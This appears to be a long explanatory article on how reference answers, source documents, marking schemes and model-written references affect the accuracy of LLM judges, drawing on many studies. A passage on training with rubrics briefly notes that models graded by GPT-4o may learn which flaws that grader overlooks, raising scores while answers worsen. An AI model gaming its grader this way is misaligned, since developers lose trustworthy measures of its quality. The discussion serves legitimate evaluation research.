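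Six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and three Chinese models, then rated the images. They gave a 1 or 2 in only 6% to 16% of cases. On the Chinese images, the Americans often gave lower ratings than the Chinese raters did, so the models, which rarely gave low ratings, came closer to the Chinese ratings. Their average error on these images was 1.83 points against the American ratings and 0.94 against the Chinese ones.

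The researchers next added five rated images to the prompt, one for each point on the scale. The ratings came from the American annotators in some versions and from the Chinese annotators in others. If a judge learns how strict to be from examples, the American ratings should have made the models harsher on the Chinese images.

Seeing rated examples moved the models slightly toward the Chinese consensus, even when the ratings came from Americans. On a scale where −1 is the Chinese consensus and 1 is the American one, the models moved from −0.35 without examples to between −0.40 and −0.44 with them. Changing whose ratings they saw made a difference of at most 0.04. The share of Chinese images rated 1 or 2 was 12.7% without examples and between 10.9% and 12.7% with them, while the share rated 5 rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. The shift added less than a tenth of a point to the average error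 against the American ratings.

Instructions worked better than examples. When instructed to answer as an American, the models moved to −0.20 on the Chinese images. Adding rated images to that instruction undid much of the gain.

These results partly match those for human examiners. Examples in the GCSE English experiment also shifted the general level of the marks without making them more accurate. But the human examiners responded to the kind of example they saw, and the Indian markers improved when their examples were more relevant, whereas the models hardly distinguished between American and Chinese ratings. Five examples may have been too few to show whose taste the ratings reflected, especially when the images covered subjects as different as food and architecture. The models' examples also apparently came without reasons, while the principal examiner had explained the marks on the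 GCSE scripts.

Graded examples could still help an LLM mark essays. Lee and colleagues tested images, and neither group's ratings were more correct than the other's. Five marked answers to the same exam question, with reasons, would give a judge much more information. But the examples may not correct a judge's severity. Developers can check by having the judge score answers that already have agreed marks, with and without the examples in its prompt, and looking at the low, middle and high marks separately.

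### Checking the scale with known answers

Researchers can also mix answers of known quality in with the answers to be judged, as exam boards do with seed items, instead of putting them in the prompt. *GPBam* used this method for its 81 German public law cases. Three LLM judges scored essays by 32 models on a scale of 0 to 100, and each essay received the median score. For each case, the researchers also submitted three control answers: the case's own reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeated the facts.

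The reference solutions all scored 100, and the other controls all scored 0. The solution to the wrong case is a useful control because it is expert legal writing, well structured and full of citations, so a judge that rewarded presentation would give it some marks. GPT-4o might well have done so, given how it marked the Polish judgments. But *GPBam* notes that these are easy tests. The judges had the reference solution, so they could recognize a copy of it, or an answer about something else, without any legal skill.

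The controls also fix only the ends of the scale. The judges differed considerably in between, as their average scores for six of the models show.

| Model that wrote the essays | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.1 | 90.5 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 62.4 | 79.0 | 61.2 |
| Mistral Large | 38.7 | 46.4 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.8 | 40.6 | 29.0 |
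| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.6 | 17.5 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 |

All three judges ranked these six models in the same order, so they disagreed mainly about how strictly to score. Qwen scored Claude Opus 5 about 16 points higher than DeepSeek did, but scored Llama 3.1 8B about 2 points lower. Shifting one judge's scores by a fixed number of points therefore wouldn't make them match the other's. A graded example in the middle of the scale might correct a judge's scores there but leave its scores for excellent work as generous as before.

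Better controls would cover the middle of the range. Real student solutions marked by several examiners would show whether a judge's 40 means the same as an examiner's 40. A researcher could test for ranking errors by changing one decisive step in a good solution, so that the law is wrong but the writing stays the same. The judge should score the altered version well below the original.

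## Source documents and partial solutions

People often have no reference answer for a piece of work but have its source material, such as the article a news summary is based on or the web pages a chatbot searched before answering. In mathematics, the nearest equivalent is a worked solution or a marking scheme, which shows one way to reach the result.

### Judging with and without the source

In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked a chatbot for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The chatbot found three passages on the subject and answered that they did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, presumably because it is fluent and suitably cautious. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that the first one gives a range of $100 to $300 per square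 foot, which even a very capable judge couldn't have learned from the answer alone.

Kumar and colleagues used seven public datasets to measure how much such material helps. They kept the judge and its instructions the same and changed what it could see. The clearest results come from LLM-AggreFact, in which people have labeled whether a document supports a claim. Three judges assessed 1,100 of these claims. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 when they saw only the claim, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. It rose to between 0.775 and 0.795 when they also saw the document.

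A more expensive judge did not make up for the missing document. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its balanced accuracy without the document was only 0.01 higher. The worst judge with the document scored 0.19 higher than Opus did without it.

With the document, the false rejection rate on supported claims fell from 43% to 15%. The balanced accuracies imply that the false acceptance rate fell less, from about 42% to 26%. So a judge with the document still accepted about a quarter of the unsupported claims, which is far more than the share of wrong answers that good judges usually accept when they have a reference answer to a short question.

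The source helped less on some other material. On summaries of long documents, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700, perhaps because the judge couldn't use so much text. On translations from English, seeing the English sentence reduced the share of errors the judge found, by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the English sentence drew the judge's attention to the meaning and away from other mistakes.

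This work warrants some caution. All three authors work for a company, Hosho, and they recorded their predictions in a private repository, so readers can't verify the dates. They derived many of the predictions from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and most of the quantitative ones failed. Of the 81 tested predictions, 32 met the standard set in advance and 50 went in the predicted direction. But they report the failures in full, and the LLM-AggreFact result relies on human labels rather than the theory.

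### How much of the source a judge needs

Long sources take a lot of compute to process, so Kumar and colleagues also tested judges that saw only part of a source. They used 166 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset of chatbot answers in which people have marked the errors. A false alarm here means that the judge criticized an answer with no marked errors.

| What the judge saw | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
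|---|---|---|
| Full source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Most relevant 11% of the source | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Everything except that 11% | 87.0% | Nearly three times as many as with the full source |
| Full source with numbered sentences, and a citation required for each complaint | 92.2% | 2.88 |

The most relevant 11% of the source was the three sentences closest to each claim in the answer. With these alone, the judge found 98% as many errors as with the full source. But false alarms increased, so the result did not meet the advance prediction. Only 33 answers had no errors, so the false alarm figures are rough.

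The third row shows why the share of errors found can mislead. Without the relevant sentences, the judge still found 87% of the errors, probably because it flagged most things it couldn't confirm. The judge behaved the same way in a separate test that gave it the source for a different answer. It found 76% of the errors, compared with 61% with no source, but false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the right source, it found 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 points, so including the relevant text seems to matter much more than leaving out the rest.

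These results are weaker evidence than those from LLM-AggreFact. The judge described errors in its own words, and a small language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. On a larger RAGTruth sample scored this way, the judge detected 65% of errors without the source and 91% with it. A different method, which gave credit whenever the judge quoted text that overlapped an error, showed 95% without the source and 92% with it, because a judge without the source quotes so much of each answer that its quotes almost always overlap the errors.

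### When a correct reference makes a judge worse

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a judge does best when it has both the source and a reference answer. They used 310 news summaries from FRANK, a dataset with a human-written reference summary for each article. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to identify the sentences that misstated the article.

| Material shown with the summary | False sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
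|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |

With no other material, the judge flagged nearly everything. Giving it the article helped it recognize which sentences were correct. Adding the reference summary removed most of this benefit, and providing the reference summary alone was no better than providing no material.

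Kumar and colleagues attribute this to articles having many correct summaries. Suppose an article reports that a council approved a new bridge that will cost $40 million. If the reference summary mentions only the approval, a judge may flag a sentence about the cost as unsupported, even though the article supports it. They also suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they didn't test this.

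This seems to contradict the *RAVEL* experiment, in which the judge did much worse without the reference. But that judge was choosing the better of two pieces of writing, not checking sentences against an article.

The summary result comes from one judge and one dataset, although repeat runs gave almost the same figures. It also depends on a small model to match complaints to sentences. A judge might do better if its instructions explained that the reference is only one acceptable summary.

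On questions with a single correct answer, the reference answer was more useful than the source passage. On 500 pairs of right and wrong answers from the HaluEval dataset, the same judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 with only the question and the answer, 0.852 with a supporting passage, 0.919 with the reference answer, and 0.903 with both.

Kumar and colleagues concede that part of the reference's advantage here is built into the dataset. Correct answers repeat the reference, so a judge that has it can hardly reject them. The judge rejected 4% of correct answers with the reference and 15% with the passage. Wrong answers give a fairer comparison, and the judge caught 88% of them with the reference and 85% with the passage. Kumar and colleagues ran this test after their planned experiments, so it was not one of their advance predictions.

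Oddly, the judge did better when it was given only the answer, without the question. Its balanced accuracy was 0.790, and it rejected 20% of correct answers instead of 54%. The question may have led the judge to generate its own answer and reject anything different, much as judges in the finance experiment did when they used their own wrong answers as references. The instructions also differed slightly between the two conditions, so this explanation is uncertain.

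### Revising work on a judge's advice

Developers often send a judge's criticism back to the model and ask for a revision, and bad criticism can damage work that was fine. Kumar and colleagues tested this with small models on instructions with requirements that a program can check (such as a word limit), factual questions, and arithmetic word problems. Programs checked the instructions and the arithmetic, and an automatic comparison with known answers scored the factual questions, so no LLM judge scored the revisions.

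| Feedback before one revision | Requirements met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the relevant material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the relevant material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Accurate report of what failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the first task, the judge without the relevant material saw the model's response but not the instruction. After its criticism, the models fixed 90 failed requirements and broke 331 that had been met. When only asked to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 as failures, and the models broke the other 146 while changing something else. On a smaller set of responses, repeating the process lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 73%, 71% and then 68%.

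Few developers would hide the whole instruction from a judge. More commonly, a judge sees the user's request but not the developer's standing instructions, which might set the format or length. When Kumar and colleagues hid only these kinds of requirements, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. On the factual questions, the judge saw the question but not the supporting passage, and its criticism did about as much harm as simply asking for a revision.

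The bare request to revise did the most harm on arithmetic, where the models changed 69 of 265 correct solutions to incorrect ones. Someone revising a response can check it against each requirement in the instruction, but a model told to revise a finished calculation may treat the request as a sign of an error.

The choice of judge mattered more here than it did on LLM-AggreFact. The judge in the table was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its criticism of arithmetic wasn't useful even when it had the relevant material. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and the same material, revision raised scores on all three tasks, by 7, 16 and 6 points. Without the material, Haiku's criticism lowered all three scores, although the drop on arithmetic was small enough to be due to chance.

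### Why a correct final answer does not make a proof sound

A judge can check a proof without consulting another document, which isn't true of a summary. Anyone who understands the problem can in principle check each step, but this is hard, and graders like to have help. The simplest help is the correct final answer, if the problem has one.

A correct final answer can come from a bad argument. Suppose a problem asks for which whole numbers n the value of n² + n is even. The answer is all of them, because n² + n = n(n + 1), and one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A candidate might instead test n = 0 to 39, get an even number each time, and conclude that the value is always even. That answer is right, but the candidate hasn't proved it. The same method would give a wrong answer if the problem asked when n² + n + 41 is prime. The value is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40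 it is 1,681, which equals 41 × 41.

Language models often make this kind of mistake. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) lists testing small cases among the common faults, along with assuming what the models need to prove, adding assumptions to the problem and inventing theorems. Many problems also have no final answer to compare, because they ask for a proof.

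The difference shows up in scores on IMO-Bench, a set of tests modeled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for school students. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right short answer to 68.2% of problems but earned only 55.2% of the marks on the easier proof problems and 17.6% on the harder ones. The short-answer and proof problems were different, so the gap isn't a direct measure of bad reasoning. But a developer who saw only the short-answer score would have had a much better impression of the model.

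### Reference solutions and marking schemes

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of different kinds of help. Three models wrote proofs for 145 competition problems, and experts scored all 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Six LLM judges then scored the same proofs with no help, with a reference solution, with a marking scheme, or with both.

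One of the problems is to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a root that is not a real number. Its marking scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials must have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that a third has two zero coefficients in a row, and 2 for proving that this is impossible if all its roots are real and different. A proof that stops after the second step can get at most 3 points.

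The table gives each judge's average distance from the experts' score, in points.

| Judge | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

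Every judge did better with a reference solution than with no help, and better still with a marking scheme. Only o3 clearly benefited from having both. With both, o3's scores were within one point of the experts' on 76.5% of proofs, up from 49.5% with no help. Two experts scoring the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

The help mattered most on bad proofs. Without it, o3 overrated proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. It scored good proofs lower than it did with both kinds of help. Ma and colleagues conclude that a judge without help struggles to tell how far a proof has progressed toward a solution.

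Marking schemes probably look somewhat better in this experiment than they would elsewhere, because the experts used the same ones. A scheme lists the steps the proof needs and how many points these experts would give for each. When Ma and colleagues replaced the schemes with newly generated ones, o3's scores moved further from the experts'. The schemes also depend on reference solutions, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them from the official solutions where these existed, so they can't replace a reference on a problem that nobody has solved.

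Luong and colleagues tested judges without any help on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 expert-scored proofs. The judges sorted each proof into one of four categories of roughly equal size, from correct to incorrect. o3 did best, sorting 54.0% of the proofs correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 30.2% of the scale, or about 2.1 points, which matches its error without help in the table.

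Luong and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the reference solutions and grading guidelines and had it score proofs by 14 models. The correlation with the experts was 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. They warn against comparing these results directly with the 54.0%. The correlations compare each model's average score over 30 problems, where many errors cancel out, whereas the 54.0% counts individual proofs.

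In a later experiment, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*). They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should each lead to specific mark deductions. Judges scored the resulting 48 proofs either with no help or with both the reference solution and the marking scheme. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

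Without help, the best judge reached 0.53. With both kinds of help, the judges gained an average of 0.06, but all remained below 0.70 in the main comparison. Two experts reached 0.76. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with the help because they often made things up instead of following the reference solution.

The small gain is surprising, since a judge with the reference could have found the inserted errors by comparing the two texts. Some judges may already have known the solutions, which were public long before the test. The exact figures are also uncertain because the test used 48 proofs.

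### Proofs that take another route

A reference solution can mislead a judge if the candidate solved the problem differently. Luong and colleagues examined individual scores from their judge with references and found that it sometimes penalized correct but unconventional proofs too heavily. Human graders need to be warned about this too. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, told its 48 experts to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it took a different approach from the reference.

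One remedy is to collect several reference solutions. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) grouped the known solutions to each proof problem by approach and wrote a separate rubric for each group. It then matched each candidate proof to the approach it followed, and the judge scored the proof with that rubric. On 90 human-graded proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores correlated at 0.766 with the human scores. A much smaller model reached 0.563 with one attempt and 0.726 with the average of five. This method can't help when a proof takes an approach that none of the reference solutions uses.

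### Checking a proof without help

The judges that Ma and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can check many proofs unaided. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models grade proofs from three sets of Olympiad-level problems as pass or fail, without any reference. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

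Strict instructions to check every step lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 percentage points because it rejected many correct proofs. The smaller models tended to make the opposite mistake and accept flawed proofs. Sometimes the judge repeated the faulty step and approved it. In other cases, it supplied a missing argument itself and gave the candidate credit for it.

Naik and colleagues turned that second habit into a test by asking the judge to repair the proof and to fail it if the repair was more than trivial. They combined this kind of instruction with several others and passed a proof if at least 8 of 12 verdicts favored it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the three sets. The judge had no new information about the problem, so it must already have been able to find many of the errors it had been missing.

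This may explain why Mahdavi and colleagues found little benefit from extra material when a judge only had to pass or fail a proof. Of the proofs that Qwen3-30B passed, 22.9% were correct when it judged without a rubric and 24.5% when it had one. On problems with a final answer, the rubric raised the share of passed solutions with a correct answer from 60.4% to 92.3%. The rubric probably let the judge compare final answers, but the judge still had to follow the argument to find a bad step in a proof. Marking schemes helped much more in Ma and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because those judges also had to decide how much partial credit to give.

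A reference solution seems to help weaker judges catch up with stronger ones. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges the reference solution but not the marking scheme for 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, agreed with the experts' pass/fail decisions 87.5% of the time (kappa 0.72). Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time (kappa 0.68) and cost about 100 times as much. Naik and colleagues had found that small models judging without references were up to about 10 points behind the best ones. Grayzel suggests that having the reference leaves the judge less to work out. The two experiments used different frontier models and different pass marks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

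Even with a reference solution, these kappas are far below the 0.98 that Claude Opus 5.5 reached on the solar cell questions with the answer key. Grayzel also tested a rule that passed a proof only if three inexpensive judges all approved it. On the full set of 1,000, the experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that this rule passed.

Unanimous judges can share a mistake. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold medal cutoff. The system used a model to check its proofs during the contest, without the official marking schemes. A separate jury of models mostly agreed with the checker, but official graders did not give every proof full marks. The paper attributes one error to a blind spot that model judges seem to share.

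## References written by models, and references that are wrong

A model can write a reference answer in seconds, and in the finance experiment GPT-4o's references worked nearly as well as the analysts'. But the researchers used only references that experts had confirmed were correct. A developer who skips this check will get some wrong references and won't know which ones. Answer keys written by people have the same problem, and on some of the hardest tests the errors affect a large share of the questions.

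### What a synthetic reference can add

A synthetic reference is one that a model wrote. It helps a judge only if it contains something the judge wouldn't have worked out while grading. Whether it does depends on where the reference came from.

A reference that the judge writes itself contains no facts the judge lacked. In the finance experiment, such references helped only on questions the judge could already solve.

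A stronger model can supply facts and solutions that the judge lacks, though a developer's best model has no stronger one to turn to.

A developer can also have one model attempt a question many times and build a reference from the attempts. Comparing the attempts can remove careless mistakes, because these tend to differ between attempts, but not a misconception that most of the attempts share.

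### References from a stronger model

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the first two sources on tasks with many acceptable answers, such as following instructions, chatting and summarizing. They took pairs of responses from five datasets in which people had marked the better response in each pair. The judges were 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, all weaker than GPT-4o, which wrote the references. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

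| Reference | Instructions to the judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Earlier prompt | 72.3% |
| Judge's own | Earlier prompt | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's | Earlier prompt | 74.0% |
| None | New prompt | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o's | New prompt, pick the response most like the reference | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o's | New prompt, with guidance on using the reference | 79.1% |

The margin of error is about 1.5 points either way. Under the earlier prompt, the judge was about as accurate with GPT-4o's reference as with its own or none. That prompt included the reference but gave little guidance on how to use it. The best new prompt instructed the judge to check facts and numbers against the reference, assess how closely each response matched it, and mark down material that went beyond it. With these instructions, GPT-4o's references raised accuracy by 5.4 points over the new prompt without them.

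The instruction to mark down extra material wouldn't suit news summaries, where a reference summary already led a judge to flag true sentences.

Weak judges gained the most from references. Mistral Nemo's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 73.2%, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen 2.5 14B's fell slightly. GPT-4o's accuracy was 87.6% with its own references and 86.8% without them. We would expect this pattern if references mostly supply ability that the judge lacks.

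Shi and colleagues also tried references from a much weaker model, Tulu 2 7B. On four of the datasets, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was 83.4% with these references, almost the same as its 83.2% with no reference. The references raised the accuracy of the small judge Qwen 2.5 7B from 71.0% to 73.1%, about as much as GPT-4o's references did.

Strong judges became more accurate when people corrected the references. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.4% without references, 86.8% with references it wrote itself, and 88.4% after people edited some of those references. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 85.3% to 86.7% and then 88.6% under the same conditions. These gains are small and come from one dataset, but they suggest that people can correct mistakes missed by the model that wrote the reference.

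### Training with references

Shi and colleagues then used references to train two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models first learned to imitate the answers that DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, gave to 60,000 instructions. Generating those answers cost about $40. Each model then wrote five of its own answers to every instruction and compared all ten pairs, either with DeepSeek's answer as a reference or without it. A final round of training taught each model to favor answers like those it had rated best over answers like those it had rated worst.

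AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the two tests in the table, use an LLM judge to compare a model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then self-judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then self-judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

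Most of the improvement came from self-judging, which added 12 to 16 points even without references. References added another 2 to 6 points. Models trained with references did about as well as models trained with a specialized reward model, which developers have to build from many human or AI preference labels.

The benefit was large on coding and mathematics, where a reference can show which answer is right, and less consistent on creative tasks. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the references for Llama, using them to judge added 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Since LLM judges produced all these scores, some of the gains may come from a style that such judges score highly.

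A fixed reference can mislead a judge when a good response takes a different approach. RevisEval, a 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues, adapts the reference to each response. A model revises the candidate's response, and the judge uses the improved version as the reference. The judge then compares an unusual but valid response with a reference that takes the same approach. But if the reviser overlooks a mistake, the mistake stays in the reference, and the judge sees the two texts agree.

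### Building a reference from many attempts

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, trained models with references that came from the models' own attempts. For each question, the training works as follows:

1. The model answers the question eight times.
2. A copy of the model from before the training reads the eight answers and writes a single answer that reconciles them. It doesn't see the question, which makes it less likely to simply produce a ninth attempt.
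3. On a mathematics problem, an attempt scores 1 if its final answer matches the combined answer's, and 0 if not. On a health question, the copy turns the combined answer into a rubric of at least five yes/no criteria, and GPT-4o checks each attempt against them. The score is the share of criteria met.
4. The training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

For example, someone might ask how to manage mildly high blood pressure. If the combined answer recommends diet, exercise and a visit to a doctor, the rubric might have five criteria: the response acknowledges the symptoms, suggests lifestyle changes, recommends seeing a doctor, avoids a definite diagnosis and has a suitable tone. A response that meets every criterion except the one on diagnosis scores 0.8.

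| Model | HealthBench before | HealthBench after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

The models never saw the correct answers to the 500 mathematics problems, but they were tested on the same problems they trained on, so these gains may not carry over to new ones. The HealthBench results come from 500 conversations that weren't used in training.

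Rubrics written from the combined answers worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics. Training with physician rubrics gave HealthBench scores of 0.39 for Gemma, 0.43 for Qwen and 0.40 for Llama. Llama scored 0.38 with rubrics written from the combined answers and 0.34 with rubrics written from the question alone, so the combined answer seems to help. Asking GPT-4o whether an attempt was equivalent to the combined answer worked worse, especially for Llama, which scored 0.18. Two good health answers are rarely equivalent, so this method probably gave few attempts any reward.

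GPT-4o graded both the training attempts and the final HealthBench test, so the models may have learned which flaws GPT-4o tends to overlook. The experiments on rubric training showed that HealthBench scores can rise while the answers get worse. Jayalath and colleagues did penalize long answers, which should have prevented the most obvious way to raise scores without improving the answers.

The mathematics results show the benefit of combining attempts more clearly. Qwen's combined answer disagreed with the majority of its attempts on 4.8% of problems and was right in 86.3% of those cases. On about 1% of problems, it was right even though all eight attempts were wrong. In one such case, a step required dividing 1/137 + 2i by 1/137, which gives 1 + 274i. One attempt left an extra 137 in the denominator, and another multiplied only part of the expression by 137. The combined answer used the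 correct parts of the reasoning and avoided both errors.

As training continues, the attempts become more alike, and the combined answer is eventually little better than a single attempt.

### When most attempts make the same mistake

The simplest way to build a reference from many attempts is to take the most common final answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons this answer can be wrong. The model's usual answer may lose the vote because of an unlucky sample, or the usual answer may itself be wrong.

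Suppose a question has two possible answers. Let ρ be the chance that a single attempt is right, and m the number of attempts. The chance that the majority vote goes against the model's usual answer is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), which shrinks quickly as m grows. This bound is the same whether the usual answer is right or wrong. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Number of attempts | Each attempt right 60% of the time | Each attempt right 40% of the time |
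|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

Taking a majority vote over more attempts makes the reference better on questions the model usually gets right and worse on the others. You can't tell from the votes which kind of question you have, because 25 attempts that mostly agree look the same in both cases.

Training on such references can make a common error more common, because the model is rewarded for repeating it and the next vote is then more lopsided. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. Training on majority answers still helped a lot on average, raising Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500 and from 7.7% to 15.8% on the much harder AIME competition.

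Liao and colleagues reduced the problem by using evidence from outside the model. A second model turned the calculations in each attempt into a short program, and attempts whose answer matched the program's output got extra votes. For example, suppose five attempts agree on a wrong answer and three reach the right one. If confirmed attempts count twice, the right answer wins 6 to 5, provided that the programs confirm all three right attempts and none of the wrong ones. The method raised the AIME score further, to 20.8%, but made little difference on MATH-500.

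*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes a more cautious vote that accepts the most common answer as a reference only if it has enough support and a clear lead over the runner-up. This filters out unlucky samples, but a misconception that nearly every attempt shares will pass easily.

There is no program to check answers to health questions. If most of a model's attempts at the bicarbonate question recommended giving the full 780 mEq at once, the combined answer would probably recommend it too. The rubric might then reward the dangerous dose.

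### Errors in published test keys

Researchers have recently found many errors in the keys of well-known tests, and in the questions themselves.

| Test | Extent of the corrections |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1,143 of 2,500 questions revised (46%), and another 689 left as uncertain (28%) |
| FrontierMath | 147 of 350 problems corrected or removed (42%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28 of 89 tasks revised (31%) |
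| ArabicMMLU | Wrong keys limit the achievable score to about 96% |
| IslamicTurathBench | 112 questions corrected (3.2%) |

The figures for Humanity's Last Exam come from Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*. The FrontierMath count follows from the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), which describes a major update on June 12th. *Jais 3* (2026) collects the figures for Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks, and for ArabicMMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026) reports its own corrections, which experts made before formal model testing began.

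The rates aren't directly comparable. The count for Humanity's Last Exam includes questions where only the worked explanation was wrong, which doesn't affect scores, and several of the other counts include faulty questions. Still, it isn't surprising that some of the hardest tests needed the most corrections, because few people can check them.

One question in Humanity's Last Exam concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked what share of the words would be accepted if the same model played both roles. The reference answer was less than 1, on the grounds that hardware introduces tiny rounding differences. The correct theoretical answer is exactly 1, so models that understood the method were marked wrong.

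Corrections like this raised the scores of all seven models in the main comparison by 8 to 12 points. GPT-5.2 improved from 33.4% to 43.3% overall, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. The faulty test had understated the models' ability, but correcting it did not change their order. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), however, cites an audit of database questions in which corrections changed the ranking of methods.

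The gains may be somewhat inflated because Zhai and colleagues partly relied on models to find suspicious questions. Wrong keys that disagree with the models are easy to notice this way, but those that match the models' mistakes are not, and correcting those keys would lower the models' scores.

Errors in an answer key matter more as candidates improve. Suppose 5% of a key's answers are wrong, and a judge fails every answer that doesn't match the key. If a weak candidate is right on 30% of questions, about 2% of its failed answers will actually be right. If a strong candidate is right on 95%, about 49% of its failed answers will be right, so a developer who studies its apparent mistakes will be looking at errors in the key about half the time.

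The program that compares answers can be faulty too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026, Epoch found a fault in its grader for one of the hardest problems. Epoch regraded past answers and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem.

### Judges that disagree with the reference

The accuracy figures in *Judging Against the Reference* show how well 13 judges followed a false reference, but they don't distinguish between the ways judges failed to follow it. The table shows which answers each judge passed on the SciQ science questions after a random wrong answer replaced the reference.

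| Judge | Passed the answer that matched the false reference | Passed the originally correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |

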